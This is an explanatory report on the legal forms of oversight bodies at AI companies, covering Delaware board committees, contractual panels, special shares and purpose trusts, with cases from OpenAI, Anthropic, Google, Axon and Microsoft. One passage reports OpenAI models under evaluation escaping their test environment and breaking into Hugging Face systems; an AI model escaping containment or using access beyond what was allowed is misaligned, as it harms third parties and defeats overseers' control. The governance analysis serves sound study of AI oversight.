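# Legal forms for oversight bodies at AI companies

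## What an oversight body needs from the law

An oversight body at an AI company is a group that checks the company's decisions on safety, ethics or public benefit. Some of these bodies only give advice, while others can overturn a decision or replace the directors who made it. Companies usually have one because the people who decide whether an AI system is safe enough to release also stand to gain from releasing it, and a company may want someone close to the decision who can say no.

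If a company announces that five outsiders will review its riskiest plans, the announcement alone gives them no right to read documents or delay a launch, and the company can later withdraw it. To block a plan that the chief executive is determined to pursue, they need a legal basis for their authority: seats on the board of directors, a contract, a share with special voting rights, or a trust that holds such a share. The choice affects who appoints the members, who can remove them, and whether a court would hear their complaint if the company ignored them.

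Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, wherever they actually work, so the footing usually has to fit Delaware corporate law.

### Stockholders, directors and officers

In a Delaware corporation, stockholders elect the directors. The directors, acting together as a board, govern the company and normally appoint its officers, such as the chief executive. The officers hire and manage everybody else.

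Section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts every corporation's business under the direction of its board. Even a large majority of stockholders cannot order the company to shelve a product, according to Open Casebook, an online law textbook. They can elect different directors or remove the current ones before their terms end, normally without giving a reason. If the directors serve staggered terms, stockholders need a cause for removal, such as misconduct, unless the company has opted out of that rule. The board decides by a majority of the directors present, as long as a majority of all directors attend.

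An oversight body outside this chain therefore starts with no power. Section 141 lets a company assign some of the board's powers to other people, but only by writing the arrangement into its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state.

The certificate ranks above the bylaws, a second set of rules that covers working matters such as how meetings run and which officers the company has. The bylaws are much easier to change. Under section 109 of the Delaware Code, stockholders can always amend them, and directors can do so only if the certificate gives them that power. A majority of the voting stock, and often the board alone, can therefore abolish an oversight body that exists only because of a bylaw.

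To change the certificate, the board must first adopt a resolution that proposes the amendment and declares it advisable. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then approve it, and the company files the result with the state. A few housekeeping changes, such as a new company name, don't need a stockholder vote. Open Casebook notes that this process prevents stockholders from starting an amendment and directors from imposing one on an unwilling majority.

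A company can make the process harder still by writing a supermajority requirement into its certificate, so that some changes need, say, 75% or 85% of the votes. Under Section 242 of the Delaware Code, removing that requirement takes the same supermajority, so an ordinary majority cannot avoid it by deleting it first.

### Directors' duties and the public benefit corporation

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are duties that a court will enforce to act loyally and carefully on someone else's behalf. *The Delaware Way*, an explanatory page from the State of Delaware, says that directors owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of their own, and care means informing themselves properly before they decide. If directors do both, Delaware courts generally defer to their decision, even a bad one, under the business judgment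 rule.

That deference leaves directors a lot of room in daily business, but less when somebody offers to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above what the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate.

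Delaware addresses this problem with the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose certificate names a specific public benefit. Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its registration statement for a public share offering, identifies the company as a PBC. OpenAI completed its conversion to a PBC in October 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

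On paper, the balancing duty protects the public, but only stockholders with large enough holdings have standing, the right to bring a particular claim before a court, to enforce it. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, which would be $10 billion of stock if the company were worth $500 billion. Once the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, which a modest investment fund could meet. Customers, employees without stock and the public at large have no claim under either rule. The statute explicitly provides that directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit.

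A plaintiff who clears the threshold still faces a test that favors directors. Directors satisfy their duties if they had no conflict of interest and their decision was informed and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Money damages are also unlikely, because a Delaware certificate of incorporation can excuse directors from paying for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones or ones made in bad faith. Under Section 365, a failure to balance interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith if the director had no conflict of interest, unless the certificate provides otherwise.

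Disclosure does little to fill the gap. The board chooses its own objectives and standards for the public benefit, and it must report on them to stockholders only once every two years. It does not have to publish the report unless the certificate or bylaws require it.

PBC status mostly gives directors discretion. They can turn down a profitable but dangerous course, or take it, without much fear of a lawsuit. Anthropic said it went beyond PBC status because the form lets directors weigh the public interest but makes them accountable only to stockholders, who alone can elect, remove and sue them. Anthropic was explaining its own design, but the text of the statute supports this account.

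### Shares that elect directors

If stockholders hold all the power, one way to give an oversight body some of it is to issue the body a special class of stock. Section 151 of the Delaware Code lets a corporation issue several classes of stock, each with its own rights. One class can have many votes per share and another none. Companies use this freedom heavily. For instance, Anthropic's 2026 offering documents provide for five classes of common stock with only one for sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The important provision for oversight is section 141, which allows a certificate of incorporation to give the holders of one class the right to elect one or more directors. That class need not carry any claim on profits.

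Suppose a company has 100 million common shares and one special share, and its certificate provides for a board of seven. The special share elects four directors and the common stock elects three. The holder of the special share therefore chooses a majority of the board, even though the share pays no dividends and is worth nothing to an investor.

An investor now buys all the common shares, and so owns the company's entire economic value and controls three seats. The holder of the special share controls four seats, enough at a full meeting to replace the chief executive or stop a product launch.

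Removing the four does not work either. For directors whom one class elects, only that class can vote on removal without cause, so the 100 million common shares count for nothing. (The wording of section 141 covers only removal *without* cause. A director guilty of serious misconduct remains exposed to a vote of the stockholders generally.)

The investor's only remaining option is to amend the certificate to abolish the special right. The amendment needs a board resolution, and at a full meeting the investor's three directors would lose that vote four to three. If one of the other four directors switched sides, the resolution would pass and the common stockholders would approve the amendment. But under section 242, an amendment that adversely changes the powers or special rights of a class also needs a majority of that class, voting separately. This class has only one share, so its holder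 can veto the amendment.

The protection has limits, which the Delaware Supreme Court set out in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation* (Seitz, 2024). Fox and Snap, two media companies, had amended their certificates to shield officers from damages for careless decisions. Holders of non-voting stock argued that they should have had a class vote because the change took away their power to sue. The court disagreed, holding that a class vote protects the powers and special rights that the certificate gives to that class, not everything that comes with owning a share. It relied partly on a 1942 precedent in which a company had enlarged a class of stock that ranked ahead of the common shares for dividends. The common stockholders were worse off, and most of their shares voted against the change, but they had no right to a separate vote because their own rights had not changed.

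A right to elect four directors, written into the certificate for one class, is well inside the protected area, but the precedent suggests a weak point. Delaware law allows the certificate to leave the size of the board to the bylaws. If it does, the common stockholders could amend the bylaws to create a board of eleven and fill the new seats themselves. The holder of the special share would still elect four directors but would no longer control the board. Even if the certificate fixed the number at seven, a company could argue from the 1942 case that enlarging the board changes the special share's relative position and leaves its right intact. A careful drafter would grant the right to elect *a majority* of the board, or require the special holder's consent to any change in its size.

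A vacant seat can also deprive an oversight body of its majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes Anthropic's board in October 2026 as having seven seats, four of them for a trust that owned one special share. One of those four was vacant, which left the trust with three of the six filled seats.

### Two tests and four forms

The example doesn't specify who holds the special share. The share gives any holder the same legal power, but if the holder is the chief executive's brother, the company has no oversight. Oversight therefore also depends on who uses the power and what ties they have to the company.

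*Independence* is the first of two tests for comparing oversight bodies. It depends on who appoints the members, who can remove them, who pays them and who may instruct them. It also depends on who can go to court to make the company respect the body's powers or to make the members do their job.

The other criterion is *ease of dissolution*, meaning whose consent is needed to abolish the body or strip it of its powers, by what majority, and how quickly it can be done. Speed matters because a company is most likely to want to get rid of its overseers during a dispute with them. A board can pass a resolution in an afternoon, but a procedure that takes three months gives employees, investors and journalists time to react.

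An oversight body can be independent of the company but easy to abolish, or the reverse. A panel of tenured professors who take no money from the company is highly independent, but if it was established only by a press release, the company can end it at any time. A certificate of incorporation could require an 85% supermajority to change or abolish a committee and still let the chief executive choose all its members.

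Companies have used four main legal forms.

| Form | Where its power comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of the board of directors | Authority that the board delegates to some of its own members | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
| Body created by a policy document or a contract | The company's own promise, which may or may not bind it in law | Google's 2019 advisory council on AI |
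| Separately incorporated entity | The shares or contractual rights that the entity owns | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Purpose trust (a trust run for a stated purpose, with no named people as beneficiaries) | Property, such as a special share, that trustees must use for the purpose | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |

An oversight body can combine several legal forms. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay up on Facebook and Instagram, uses a purpose trust, a limited liability company and a set of contracts.

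### An early answer: inside or outside the company

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier's *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) was among the first papers to treat legal structure as a design question for AI companies. Google's council had closed one week after its announcement, amid resistance to some of its members. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, had resigned over a plan for taser-equipped drones in schools, on which the company had not consulted them. Schuett and colleagues looked for a sturdier design, and mainly distinguished between internal and external boards.

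An internal body, in their scheme, is a team or working group of employees. Almost the only advantage they saw in it was better access to information, because its members know the company and the people in it. Senior management or the board of directors can disband it at will, its members are poorly protected if they take an unpopular position, and it cannot enforce its decisions.

An external body is a separate legal entity, such as a nonprofit or a PBC, that has a contract with the company. The overseers might sit on the entity's board, or work under contract for the entity or the company. Schuett and colleagues thought this arrangement more independent, because the company's internal incentives affect outsiders less, and a more credible commitment, because a contract can bind the company. One external body could also serve several companies and build expertise by doing so. But they expected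 few companies to agree to it, because it would limit their freedom, and they thought outsiders would be slower to learn how the company works.

A contract can make an oversight body's decisions binding in the sense that the company is obliged to follow them, but Schuett and colleagues thought the worst legal consequence of refusing would be liability for breach of contract. That is slightly too strong, since courts sometimes order a party to perform a contract when money would be an inadequate remedy. But it is probably close to what a company's lawyers would tell a chief executive who was thinking of ignoring an adverse ruling. Because they saw legal enforcement as limited, Schuett and colleagues gave some weight to pressure from outside the law, such as publishing the body's decisions or resigning in protest.

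Their advice on membership directly concerns the body's independence. They favoured letting the body choose its own later members, since a company that fills each vacancy can change the body's direction over time. They argued that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, and that a member's substantive decisions should never count as such a reason.

Two of the arrangements described above fit poorly into the division between inside and outside bodies. Directors on a board committee are inside the company, but they need not be its employees, and they can exercise board powers that no staff working group has. Director-electing stock gives an outside body power without a contract over individual decisions. If the directors ignore the body's concerns, it can replace them instead of having to sue for breach.

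## Board committees

A board committee is the easiest of the four forms to set up. The directors vote to create it, appoint its members from among themselves and give it whatever powers they choose. They don't need a stockholder vote, a filing with the state or a new legal entity.

### How section 141(c) works

Section 141(c) of the Delaware Code sets the rules for board committees. A looser version applies to corporations formed since July 1996, which include today's AI companies. The board creates a committee by resolution and names one or more directors to it. The committee can exercise "all the powers and authority of the board" to the extent that the resolution or the bylaws allow.

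If the board's resolution gives a safety committee broad enough authority, the committee could order the chief executive to hold back a model, and the order would have the same force as one from the whole board. By default, committees follow the board's rules on attendance and voting, so two directors on a committee of three can stop a launch even if the board has seven members.

Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* describes a board as able to delegate almost all of its authority. Apart from the election or removal of directors, however, a committee cannot approve or recommend to stockholders any matter on which the statute requires a stockholder vote. Such matters include mergers and amendments to the certificate of incorporation. A committee also cannot adopt, change or repeal a bylaw. A safety committee can therefore decide on releases, testing and security, but it cannot protect its own existence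 by writing itself into the bylaws or proposing a clause in the certificate.

Only directors can be members of a board committee. A company may invite an outside scientist to attend every meeting and advise, but it cannot use section 141(c) to give the scientist a vote on how the committee uses the board's powers. The restriction keeps those powers with people whom stockholders elect and courts can hold to fiduciary duties. The simplest way to give the scientist a vote is to have the scientist elected as a director first.

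The board can dissolve by resolution any committee it created by resolution. On a board of seven, four directors make a quorum, and three of those four can vote to dissolve the committee, replace its members or narrow its mandate. *Understanding Executive Committees in Delaware Corporations*, an online guide, adds that the full board can overrule an executive committee's actions. The same should hold for a safety committee's veto.

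### What members gain from being directors

The committee's orders have authority inside the company because they come from the board, which appoints the chief executive. An outside panel that wants to delay a launch has to persuade someone with authority or go to court over a contract.

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law also lets any director inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. If the company refuses, the director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for corporate disputes, to order access. Outside overseers see only what their contract entitles them to or what the company chooses to show them.

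Committee members owe the company the same fiduciary duties as other directors, so stockholders can sue a member who acts disloyally. Members of a safety committee therefore cannot treat safety as their only concern.

Section 141 also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, committees or carefully chosen experts. Members of a safety committee can therefore act on an outside laboratory's test results without repeating the tests. The other directors can rely on the committee in the same way, which may tempt them to stop asking their own questions.

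Section 141(c) doesn't give a committee staff or money. For audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts, federal law fills some of this gap. It requires companies listed on American exchanges to have an audit committee of independent directors, lets the committee hire its own lawyers and advisers, and makes the company pay for them. A safety committee gets independent members, advisers and funding only if the board provides them.

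### The duty to monitor

Delaware law gives directors a selfish reason to set up a safety committee. In *In re Caremark* (1996), the Court of Chancery considered a health care company that had paid about $250 million over claims that it gave doctors kickbacks for referring patients. The court wrote that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings such problems to their attention. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it.

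Both routes require bad faith, which makes these cases very hard to win. If directors do lose, the certificate cannot excuse them from paying damages, because the law treats this kind of failure as disloyalty. A stockholder with a single share can bring the claim on the company's behalf, after persuading the court that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue its own members. A suit over a PBC's balancing duty, by contrast, requires a minimum holding.

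For two decades, courts dismissed most oversight claims against directors early. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made boards take such claims more seriously. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made only ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A stockholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results that never appeared in the board's minutes. The company replied that it had followed food regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company with one product and that the board itself had to make an effort to monitor it.

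The Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had several committees, but according to the complaint none was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee focused on financial risks. The court refused to dismiss the claim against the directors. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

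By analogy with the listeria at Blue Bell, an AI company's board takes a legal risk if it has no regular process for hearing about the safety of the company's models. The analogy is imperfect because Delaware judges have enforced the duty of oversight mainly where a company broke the law or ignored safety regulation, and they have been reluctant to penalize directors for misjudging a business risk. In *In re Citigroup* (2009), for example, the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that directors had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages.

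More laws now apply to AI companies. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that OpenAI faces penalties under California's SB 53 if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. A board that never checked whether the company followed its framework would be closer to Blue Bell's position than to Citigroup's.

Whether directors meet their duty of oversight depends much more on having a process than on the quality of the decisions it produces. A committee that meets every quarter, hears from the safety team and keeps minutes gives directors a good defense, even if it approves every launch. They are at risk if they receive an alarming report and do nothing.

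### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Less than ten days earlier, it had dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people (Fortune, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, whose decisions it would review.

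OpenAI announced a stronger version of its Safety and Security Committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Sam Altman left the committee. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. According to Fortune (2024), the committee had been able to make recommendations and could now delay launches. OpenAI's wording was less definite. It said the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and have authority to delay a release. The board could have overruled the committee if they had disagreed.

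OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 changed the committee's legal position. OpenAI now has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, so the company's directors cannot dissolve it. It has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but not the powers of the company's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured this right when they allowed the restructuring. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI has not published the contract, and Not For Private Gain notes that outsiders therefore don't know which decisions count as matters of "safety and security".

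The committee has used its power. In November 2025, Kolter told the Associated Press that the new agreements largely confirmed what the committee could already do, but declined to say whether it had ever held up a release, according to Fortune (2025). In May 2026, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that management had not resisted.

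Kolter's answers are good evidence that a committee can slow down a leading AI company, but they leave out how long the delays lasted and how much they cost. The lack of resistance might mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything that management would find hard to accept.

The committee faced a harder test in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were responsible. Not For Private Gain traces the warning signs back to May. On June 27, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. It is not public whether anyone told the committee at the time. OpenAI later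 said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

All this happened before any decision about a release, so a power to block releases was of little use. The committee's mandate does cover the development of models, but its members serve part-time and depend on employees to tell them what is going wrong. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had its own staff to oversee the company. The advocacy groups have an interest in finding fault, but OpenAI could answer this criticism by publishing how many people work for the committee.

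The committee's membership also overlaps with the company's board. In late 2025, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sat on both, and only Kolter did not. A director who sits on both may back a launch on the company's board and then review it on the committee. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Christiano, like Kolter, is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. If the earlier members have all stayed, two of the committee's five members are now not members of that board.

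Because Kolter and Christiano are not directors of the company, they have no director's right to inspect its records. They depend instead on their access as observers, the contract and what their colleagues share with them.

### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's committee is part of the company's own board. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, the company's October 2026 filing for a public share offering named the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Under Delaware's default rules, a committee of two can act only if both members attend and agree, so either one could stop it from ordering a delay.

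The committee's stated remit is modest. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that it "helps oversee model safety and security". That wording could describe a committee that can stop a release or one that only receives briefings. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and an employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and a model can go ahead.

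The policy makes one exception. The full board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the purpose trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors, must both approve the risk report if Anthropic wants to proceed largely because its model would add little to the risks that other companies' systems already pose. Sharma mentions no decision that needs the committee's approval.

Sharma, who advises standards bodies on AI risk, argues that companies should specify before a dispute who can order a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should record the reasons before the release. Sharma also suggests that finance chiefs work out what a 90-day delay would cost before the board approves a launch, since directors who first learn the cost during a dispute will find it harder to insist on the delay. Any of this could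 go into a committee's charter.

The committee's main strength is how its members get their board seats. Narasimhan and Liddell both hold seats that the LTBT fills, according to loops. The chief executive cannot remove them from the board, and ordinary stockholders cannot do so without cause.

The trust-elected directors' places on the committee are less secure, because the whole board controls committee membership. During the board vacancy in October 2026, these directors had only half the votes, and the chief executive could break a tie. The board could therefore have dissolved a committee even if every trust-elected director objected. A fourth trust-elected director would have given them a majority and prevented this.

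### Making a committee harder to abolish

The weakest protection is to put the committee in the bylaws. The board must then amend the bylaws before it can dissolve the committee, but most certificates let directors change bylaws, so this adds only one more vote at the same meeting. A better bylaw would use section 141(b), which allows bylaws to require more than a simple majority for a board decision. It could, for instance, require the votes of six out of seven directors to abolish the committee. The bylaw must also apply the same threshold to its own repeal, or four directors could repeal it first and then abolish the committee.

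A clause in the certificate of incorporation is much stronger, since the directors cannot change it without the stockholders' approval. It could fix the committee's powers and reserve its seats for directors elected by a particular class of stock. It could also give those directors extra votes, which under section 141(d) would normally also count in committee.

The protection that the stockholder vote adds depends on who holds the shares. According to Anthropic's registration statement, a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. If repealing a clause that protects the safety committee took only an ordinary majority, the founders could approve the repeal on their own once the board had proposed it. A supermajority requirement, or a separate vote for the trust's special share, would give someone else a veto.

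A company can also promise by contract to keep a committee. In 2024 Vice Chancellor Laster of the Court of Chancery ruled on an agreement in which the investment bank Moelis & Company made its founder a promise about who would sit on the board's committees. Laster held that such promises took away powers that section 141 gives to the board, and that a company wanting these limits had to put them in its certificate. Within months, Delaware's legislature changed the law to let companies make such agreements with their stockholders. The OpenAI Foundation is a stockholder of OpenAI Group PBC, so its safety committee's right of approval seems to be the kind of contractual right that the new law permits.

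Under OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general, the Foundation must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. This allows an official who neither works for OpenAI nor owns its stock to object before the change happens. But notice is weaker than a right of consent, and its value depends on how closely a busy public office follows the company. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive a public share offering.

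### Can a committee be more independent than its board?

Critics can argue that none of this makes a committee more independent than the board that appoints it. If the chief executive's allies control the board, they will choose the committee's members and replace any who cause trouble. Fried, who studies people appointed to guard a company's mission, made a similar argument about OpenAI to Fortune, saying that Altman selected the current board, that nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and that they are hardly more constrained than the directors of 2023 were.

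A board can leave its executives off a committee, and the remaining directors may then question a launch more freely than they would with the chief executive in the room. OpenAI's committee became more independent in this sense when Sam Altman left it, although the same board still appointed it. But the board can take away that freedom, and it is most likely to do so when the committee demands something expensive.

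A board's independence depends on who elects it. If an outside body fills most of the seats, the directors who control the committee don't owe their positions to management or investors. Anthropic's arrangement fits this description, at least while the trust's seats are filled. OpenAI's fits it less well. The Foundation elects the company's directors, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are largely electing themselves.

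Even an independent board can be forced to reverse a lawful decision. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, which they had the legal right to do. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). Most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board. A committee that gets its authority from a board has no more protection against that kind of pressure than the board had.

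## Bodies created by a policy document or a contract

Only directors can vote on a board committee, so a company that wants outside scientists or ethicists to judge its plans needs another kind of body. Often it announces a council, publishes a charter for it or signs a contract. The company can do any of these without a stockholder vote or a state filing, and it can invite anyone to join. The members' power depends on what the company has promised them and who could enforce that promise.

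### From an announcement to a contract

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company wants five outside scientists to review each new model before release. The simplest method is to publish a blog post naming them as an advisory council. Courts generally don't enforce a promise if the company received nothing in return for it, so the post isn't binding. A scientist who gave up other work because of the announcement might recover some of that loss, but no court would order the company to keep the council.

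The company could go further and publish a charter that lists the decisions the council reviews and how the company must respond to its advice. Employees and journalists could then see when the company departs from it. But the company can normally amend or withdraw its charter without anyone else's consent. If the company never meant to follow the charter, the Federal Trade Commission might treat it as a deception of consumers, and investors who relied on it might sue for their losses. Neither remedy would give the scientists any say over a release.

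In an individual contract with each scientist, the company typically promises a fee and access to information, and the scientist promises time and confidentiality. Members of Meta's Oversight Board have service contracts of this general kind. A scientist could sue for unpaid fees, or for the fees for the rest of a fixed term if the company ended it early. If the contract lets either side leave on 30 days' notice, the claim for early termination is worth about a month's fees. The contract could also oblige the company to follow the council's decisions, though few companies would want to agree to this.

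Finally, two companies can create a panel by contract. An AI developer and its cloud provider might agree that neither will release a powerful model until a joint panel approves it. If the developer ignores the panel, the cloud provider can sue for its losses or ask a court to stop the release, but the panel's members usually cannot. The two companies can also agree at any time to change the contract and abolish the panel, even if all its members object.

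### Who can enforce a contract, and what they can win

Under a rule called *privity*, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so the panel's members cannot sue. The main exception is for a *third-party beneficiary*, an outsider to whom the parties meant to give a right. For example, a widow can claim on her husband's life insurance even though only he and the insurer signed the policy. Someone who benefits only incidentally from a contract has no such claim, and that includes the public when it gains from a safety panel's work.

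Companies often rule out the exception for third-party beneficiaries by stating in the contract that there are none. An oversight body that wants to go to court therefore needs either its own contract with the company or a clause in someone else's contract that expressly lets it sue.

Winning the case might not help much, because the usual remedy for breach of contract is *damages*, money that compensates the plaintiff for a loss, and that loss must be the plaintiff's own. Legal 500, an online guide to law firms, discusses a failed merger in which Consolidated Edison, a New York utility, had agreed to buy Northeast Utilities and pay its stockholders more than the market price for their shares. A federal appeals court, applying New York law, held that Northeast could not sue for the lost premium, because the company had not lost it.

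The same difficulty is worse for an oversight body. If a company releases a dangerous model against the body's decision, many people may suffer, but the body's members have probably lost nothing except any unpaid fees, so any damages a court awarded them would be very small.

Anyone who wants to hold the company to the contract would need *specific performance*, a court order to do what the contract requires, or an injunction, which can forbid the company to break it. Courts grant these orders when money would be an inadequate remedy, and they are more willing to do so if the contract provides for them. Twitter's 2022 merger agreement with Elon Musk had such a clause. When Musk tried to withdraw, Twitter sued for an order to complete the purchase, and Musk completed it before the trial.

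Judges are reluctant to supervise a long working relationship, so whether a court will enforce a promise depends partly on its wording. A promise to "cooperate with the council in good faith" for five years would be hard to enforce by court order. A promise not to release a particular model until the council has voted is much easier to enforce, because a judge can tell at once whether the company has obeyed. The council would also have to act quickly, because a court order can't undo the release of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, once the company has published them.

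### Google, DeepMind Health and Axon

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. Its eight outside members were to meet four times that year and advise on questions such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender people and immigration. Critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, publicly declined to serve. Google cancelled the council on April 4, before it met.

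Google closed the council because its choice of members had angered its own staff, not to silence a critic. A stronger legal form would not have prevented that. But the council had no fixed terms and no procedure for removing members, so the easiest way out was to end the whole project. With those rules, Google might have had to settle the dispute over one or two people and keep the council.

DeepMind's panel lasted longer. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, started a health division in February 2016. The division worked with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, on Streams, an app that warned doctors about patients with kidney injuries. The project gave DeepMind access to the records of about 1.6 million patients, which soon caused public controversy. In July 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of independent reviewers, including the editor of *The Lancet* and a former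 member of parliament. The reviewers were unpaid but had a budget to hire experts, and they published annual reports.

The panel used that freedom to commission a security audit, and in its 2018 report it pressed DeepMind to explain how the health division would make money and relate to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In November 2018, while DeepMind was still negotiating with Google over its own independence, the companies announced that the Streams team would move to Google. The panel closed, and DeepMind explained that it had designed the panel for a British organization and that Streams was becoming a global project.

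The reviewers had no way to object to a reorganization that removed what they were reviewing. Commercial contracts often deal with this risk by binding whoever takes over the business. An oversight contract could likewise require a new owner of the product to keep the reviewers or pay damages.

Axon, the police equipment maker, gave its AI ethics board more support. It set up the board in 2018 and paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting attended. The Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school, provided staff and drafted reports. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to.

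In the spring of 2022 a majority of Axon's AI ethics board voted against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. On May 24 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon announced plans for Taser drones in schools. It had not consulted the board about using them there. Axon paused the project on June 5 amid criticism, and the next day nine board members announced their resignations.

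Axon replaced the board late that year with an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council. Schuett and colleagues note that the new council gives feedback on only a limited number of products. The resignations probably helped stop the drones, but they also removed the people most willing to oppose the company. Axon then decided how much the new council would see.

### The joint Microsoft and OpenAI safety board

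Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and has built OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company could release a model that would embarrass the other. According to Microsoft (2023), the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board date to 2021. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one had to be reviewed before it was first released or used in a product. Staff prepared detailed files for the board on the model's risks and what they had done to reduce them.

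OpenAI (2023) described the board as approving either company's decisions to deploy such models. It had no role in earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model. GPT-4 was the first model that qualified for its review. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the finished product.

On paper this was a real veto, but Microsoft had already bypassed it. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 through its Bing search engine on users in India without their knowledge. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. Microsoft had confirmed in 2024, after first denying it, that an early version of the model reached users before the board had reviewed it.

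OpenAI did not sue. The companies have not published the terms behind the board, so it is unclear whether the test broke a contract or only an agreed procedure. Even if OpenAI had a strong claim, it would have had to sue the company that supplied most of its money and computing power. A right to sue does little for an oversight body if the party holding that right depends too heavily on the other party to risk a dispute.

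It is also unclear whether the board still exists. OpenAI warned in 2023 that the board's role "may evolve", and the companies did not mention the board when they announced new terms in October 2025 and April 2026. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) leaves the final decision to deploy a model to executives or their delegates and gives no role to a joint board. But the framework mainly covers models Microsoft develops itself, so it does not show that the companies have abolished the board.

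### The panel for verifying AGI

The other panel had a commercial purpose. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to change once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the idea back to 2019. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague for a contract worth billions. According to documents that The Information reported on in 2024, the companies had agreed to define AGI financially, as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors.

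OpenAI had an interest in declaring AGI early, so its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft required an independent expert panel to verify any such declaration (summarized in Microsoft, 2025). If the panel agreed, OpenAI could stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel or who would choose its members.

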